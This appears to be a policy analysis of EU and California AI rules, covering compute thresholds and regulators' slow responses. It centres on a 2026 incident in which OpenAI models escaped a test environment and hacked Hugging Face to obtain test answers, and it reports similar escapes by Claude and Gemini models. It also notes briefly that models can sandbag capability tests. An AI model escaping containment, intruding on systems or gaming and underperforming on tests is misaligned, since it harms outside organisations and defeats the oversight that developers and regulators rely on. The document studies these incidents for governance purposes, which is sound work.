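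Public criticism has focused more on the speed and staffing of the Commission's enforcement of the Act than on the panel's voting rule or confidentiality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced such criticism within the EU. In their November open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups also called for stronger enforcement. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

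These complaints affect the panel because the AI Office handles every alert. With few technical staff, the Office might close a difficult alert or ask for more information to gain time. The July amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no amount and leaves that to the normal budget procedure. Its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise.

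Most panel members are part-time advisers with other jobs, and more staff would not change that. The regulation caps the panel at 60 experts, though the Commission can propose a different limit after seeing how the panel works. A cheaper change would be to pay members for alerts they start themselves, at least when a third of the panel considers the case worth pursuing. The AI Office would still decide how to respond to these alerts, but it would have less influence over which models the experts can afford to investigate.

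## Two assumptions checked against every source

Events since September 2024 have cast doubt on two of the four premises. Reasoning models brought large gains that did not depend on larger training runs, which counts against premise 1, that training compute tracks capability. The intrusion at Hugging Face counts against premise 4, that risk to outsiders begins when a developer places a model on the market. The evidence against premise 1 took more than a year to appear clearly in public sources, while the evidence against premise 4 took less than two weeks.

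### Reasoning models and premise 1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The table counts months from then.

| Published | Lag | Source | How clearly it counts against premise 1 | Regulators' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4 months | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Unclear, because reasoning models were new | None |
| April 2025 | 7 months | AI Index, 2025 edition | Indirectly, through higher scores | In July, the Commission adopts another test based on training compute |
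| September 2025 | 12 months | Epoch AI on GPT-5 | Clearly, but from estimates | California enacts its 10^26 definition in the same month |
| October 2025 | 13 months | First Key Update | Clearly | None |
| February 2026 | 17 months | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Clearly, with a warning about thresholds | In July, the EU amends the Act but not Article 51 |
| April 2026 | 19 months | AI Index, 2026 edition | Weakly, through parameter counts | None |

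The 2025 AI Index reported that OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower. An official could already have concluded from this in April 2025 that developers can raise a model's capability by using more computing power at run time. The scores did not show how much of the gap came from training, because OpenAI had disclosed neither model's training compute.

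The First Key Update, which found that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs, appeared 398 days after o1-preview. Writing and review took only about two months of that time. Before then, evidence was still accumulating, and the team had no shorter publication between yearly editions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their article on the update that the finding had important implications for governance.

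Neither threshold had changed by 6 December 2026, 417 days after the Key Update. That is longer than the experts took to publish the finding. Governments also came to rely more on training compute. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and California wrote its own threshold into law two months later. California's first scheduled review of its definition is due almost 28 months after the release of o1-preview.

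The two panels started too late to shorten these delays. The UN panel published its first report 22 months after o1-preview was released, and the EU panel had no members until a month before that report.

### Is premise 1 refuted or only weakened?

Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5 72B matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with much less compute, which counts against the EU's version of the premise. But two comparisons don't establish a pattern, and they cover general ability rather than dangerous capabilities.

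Dangerous capabilities did rise during the same period. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the best models' success rate at writing working exploits for known software flaws in a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. GPT-5 also found more previously unknown flaws than GPT-4.1, with 22 confirmed compared with seven. But both models may be above 10^25 FLOP. If so, their results show that models above the threshold can differ greatly, but not that models below it are equally dangerous.

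California's definition is more vulnerable to counterexamples because it has no exceptions. GPT-5 might fall below its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and rough estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the threshold. If GPT-5 is below it, the definition excludes a model that OpenAI released with extra safeguards because it might help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so outsiders cannot check.

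The evidence therefore weakens premise 1 without refuting the presumption in EU law.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can be useful even if it measures capability badly. A regulator cannot examine every model closely, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to examine. On this view, the threshold only has to select a group in which capable models are much more common than among the rest.

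Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 20 have high-impact capabilities and 30 are above the threshold. The table compares a year in which capability follows compute closely with a later year in which better training methods have made many smaller models capable.

| | Capable models above the threshold | Capable models below it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 16 of 30 (53%) | 4 of 170 (2%) |
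| Later year | 8 of 30 (27%) | 12 of 170 (7%) |

In the later year, a model above the threshold is still almost four times as likely to be capable as one below it. A regulator with time to examine 30 models would do much better using the filter than choosing at random. But the filter misses 12 of the 20 capable models, up from four.

Capability tests would be a more direct filter than training compute, but their results are available only after training. A model can also lower its test score by deliberately underperforming, but it cannot change the amount of compute used to train it.

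Developers with the largest training runs can also use the new reasoning techniques. This helps the defence, because models trained with very high compute are likely to stay near the frontier even if smaller models catch up with last year's best.

The defence works only if regulators have another way to find the models that the filter misses. The EU has one, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California doesn't, so its threshold determines which models the law covers, instead of which ones to examine first. Lowering the threshold would automatically include more small but capable models, but it would also include more ordinary ones and make premise 2 harder to defend.

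### The Hugging Face intrusion and premise 4

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's answers, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face's security team detected the activity on its systems and stopped it.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later, it added that the unreleased model among them was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. That statement, 12 days after the first disclosure, was the clearest evidence against premise 4. Fortune reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, so the table counts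 from the first disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Who reported or responded | How clearly it counts against premise 4 | Regulators' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 0 | Hugging Face | Partly, because the agent's origin was not yet public | None |
| 21 July | 5 | OpenAI | Clearly, because one of the models was unreleased | None |
| 28 July | 12 | OpenAI | More clearly, because that model was never meant for release | The Commission is in talks with OpenAI by 1 August |
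| 21 September | 67 | UN panel | Clearly, with expert analysis | None in direct response |
| 9 October | 85 | EU scientific panel | A discussion, with no published finding | Information requests, reported on 14 October |
| 4 December | 141 | Bloomberg | No new evidence on the premise | Formal investigations reportedly planned |

OpenAI's models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company distinguished from the "pre-release" model. Andrš quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which found that the internal-only model had the broadest confirmed role. This finding counters the objection that a released model might have caused the harm, and one such case is enough to refute premise 4.

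Other developers lost control of models in tests too. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. These cases are weaker evidence against premise 4 unless the models were unreleased, since a developer can also lose control of a model it has already released. They do suggest that the problem extends beyond one company's test environment.

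The premise may have failed before July. Soares also reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the AI Act required.

The EU's monitoring had a gap when this incident occurred. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission intended to rely on the scientific panel's alerts for the year before its own full powers began in August 2026. But the panel had no members until June, so it could not have sent an alert in May.

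### The official response

The Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began the next day. By 21 September, it had sent a first round of formal information requests to AI providers.

Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described that round of requests to the scientific panel on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions included whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not escape.

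Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office considered insufficient. The US Federal Trade Commission sent the two companies formal demands for documents on the same day, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

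*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal EU investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission took about three months to make formal requests about the incidents, and may take another two or three to open investigations. This is much faster than its response on premise 1, partly because it could use existing powers against particular companies. None of these steps changes the rule.

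### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Act has two exemptions that could protect OpenAI. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions.

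An unnamed Commission official claimed less than full control over testing. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, the official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU.

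The Commission also told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that providers' duties cover a model's whole life, beginning with its large pre-training run. The two statements are compatible if duties exist during testing but the AI Office enforces them only once a failure has reached the market. The Office would then have to wait for harm before acting, even when it knows a test environment is insecure.

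Two facts about the models could decide whether the exemptions apply. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that Article 2(6) exempts only models used exclusively for research and development. If OpenAI's staff also used the prototype for ordinary office work, the company might lose that exemption. An AI developer could reply that almost all of its technical work is research.

The second fact is whether GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the test. If it was, Article 2(8) would not exempt the test of that model, because the exemption covers only activity before release. The Commission could then bring a case about Sol without first showing that the Act covers the prototype. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

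The Act's remedies also depend on premise 4. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but the prototype was never on the market, and OpenAI had deactivated it by 28 July. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can shut down one model and switch to another. He suggested that regulators specify measures such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems. A fine would still be possible, but it would not necessarily make the next test safer.

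The importance of the refutation depends on the legal dispute. If Scannell is right, the Act relies heavily on a false premise, and only legislators can fix it. If the Commission is right, the AI Office can act anyway, at least after an escape has affected the EU.

### What capability datasets would have recorded

Capability datasets could not have detected the failure of premise 4, however quickly their staff updated them. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Benchmarks mainly measure ability, and they contain no information about whether a company's test environment is secure.

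Epoch AI's data-centre records cannot show whether a test stayed inside a building's network or got out. Even if Epoch had tested the prototype, a high cybersecurity score would have shown only that the model could break into systems, not that it had.

A capability dataset might even have recorded the intrusion as progress. The models were looking for the answers to their test, and if they had used them without anyone noticing, they would have scored higher.

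Incident databases are better suited to this premise, but they depend on disclosure. Hugging Face noticed the attack, had the expertise to investigate it and chose to publish. A smaller company might not have managed any of this. The EU panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading developers' security practices were inadequate, which, according to Euronews, raised concerns that many incidents go unreported.

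The UN's expert panel came closer to anticipating the problem. In a preliminary report published on 1 July, 15 days before Hugging Face's disclosure, it found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions and noted growing evidence that some do not, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network. But the warning was general and gave regulators no specific model or company to investigate.

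### Sources that share data and people

Sources may agree because each has separate evidence or because they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose two sources each miss 10% of important changes. Both will miss the same change 1% of the time (10% × 10%) if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time if they rely entirely on the same dataset.

Most pairs of sources fall between these extremes. Suppose half of each source's misses come from a shared dataset and the other half have separate causes. The dataset then makes both sources miss 5% of changes, and their separate errors coincide on another 0.25% (5% × 5%).

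| Share of misses caused by the shared dataset | Chance that both sources miss a change |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half | 5.25% |
| Nine-tenths | 9.01% |
| All | 10% |

This affects how reassured an official can be when sources report nothing. If there is a 30% chance that a premise has failed, and two independent sources report nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If the sources share all their data, it falls only to about 4%. An official who wrongly treated them as independent would underestimate the risk tenfold.

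The sources on premise 1 are far from independent, because the AI Index and the International AI Safety Report both draw on Epoch AI's data. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 has a 20% chance of being wrong, that chance is still 20% after five other publications cite it.

Some of the evidence does not depend on Epoch's estimates for closed models. The s1 experiment compared a model with itself, so its result requires no estimate of training compute, and the figure for Kimi K2 comes from numbers Moonshot published. An official should give these results more weight than another citation of the GPT-5 estimate.

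The sources also have contributors in common. Maslej worked on both the AI Index and the First Key Update, and Bengio leads the Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is listed as an EU panel member on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The UN brief came out only 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting on the same kind of incident. Shared members can bring the same judgement about which risks deserve attention to each body.

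The original observations for premise 4 came from two companies with different interests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems, while OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity internally. Later accounts are mostly interpretations of the companies' evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour under an arrangement with OpenAI, and the UN panel drew on METR's investigation and the companies' disclosures. The AI Office could add a more independent account by inspecting the companies' records instead of relying on their written answers.
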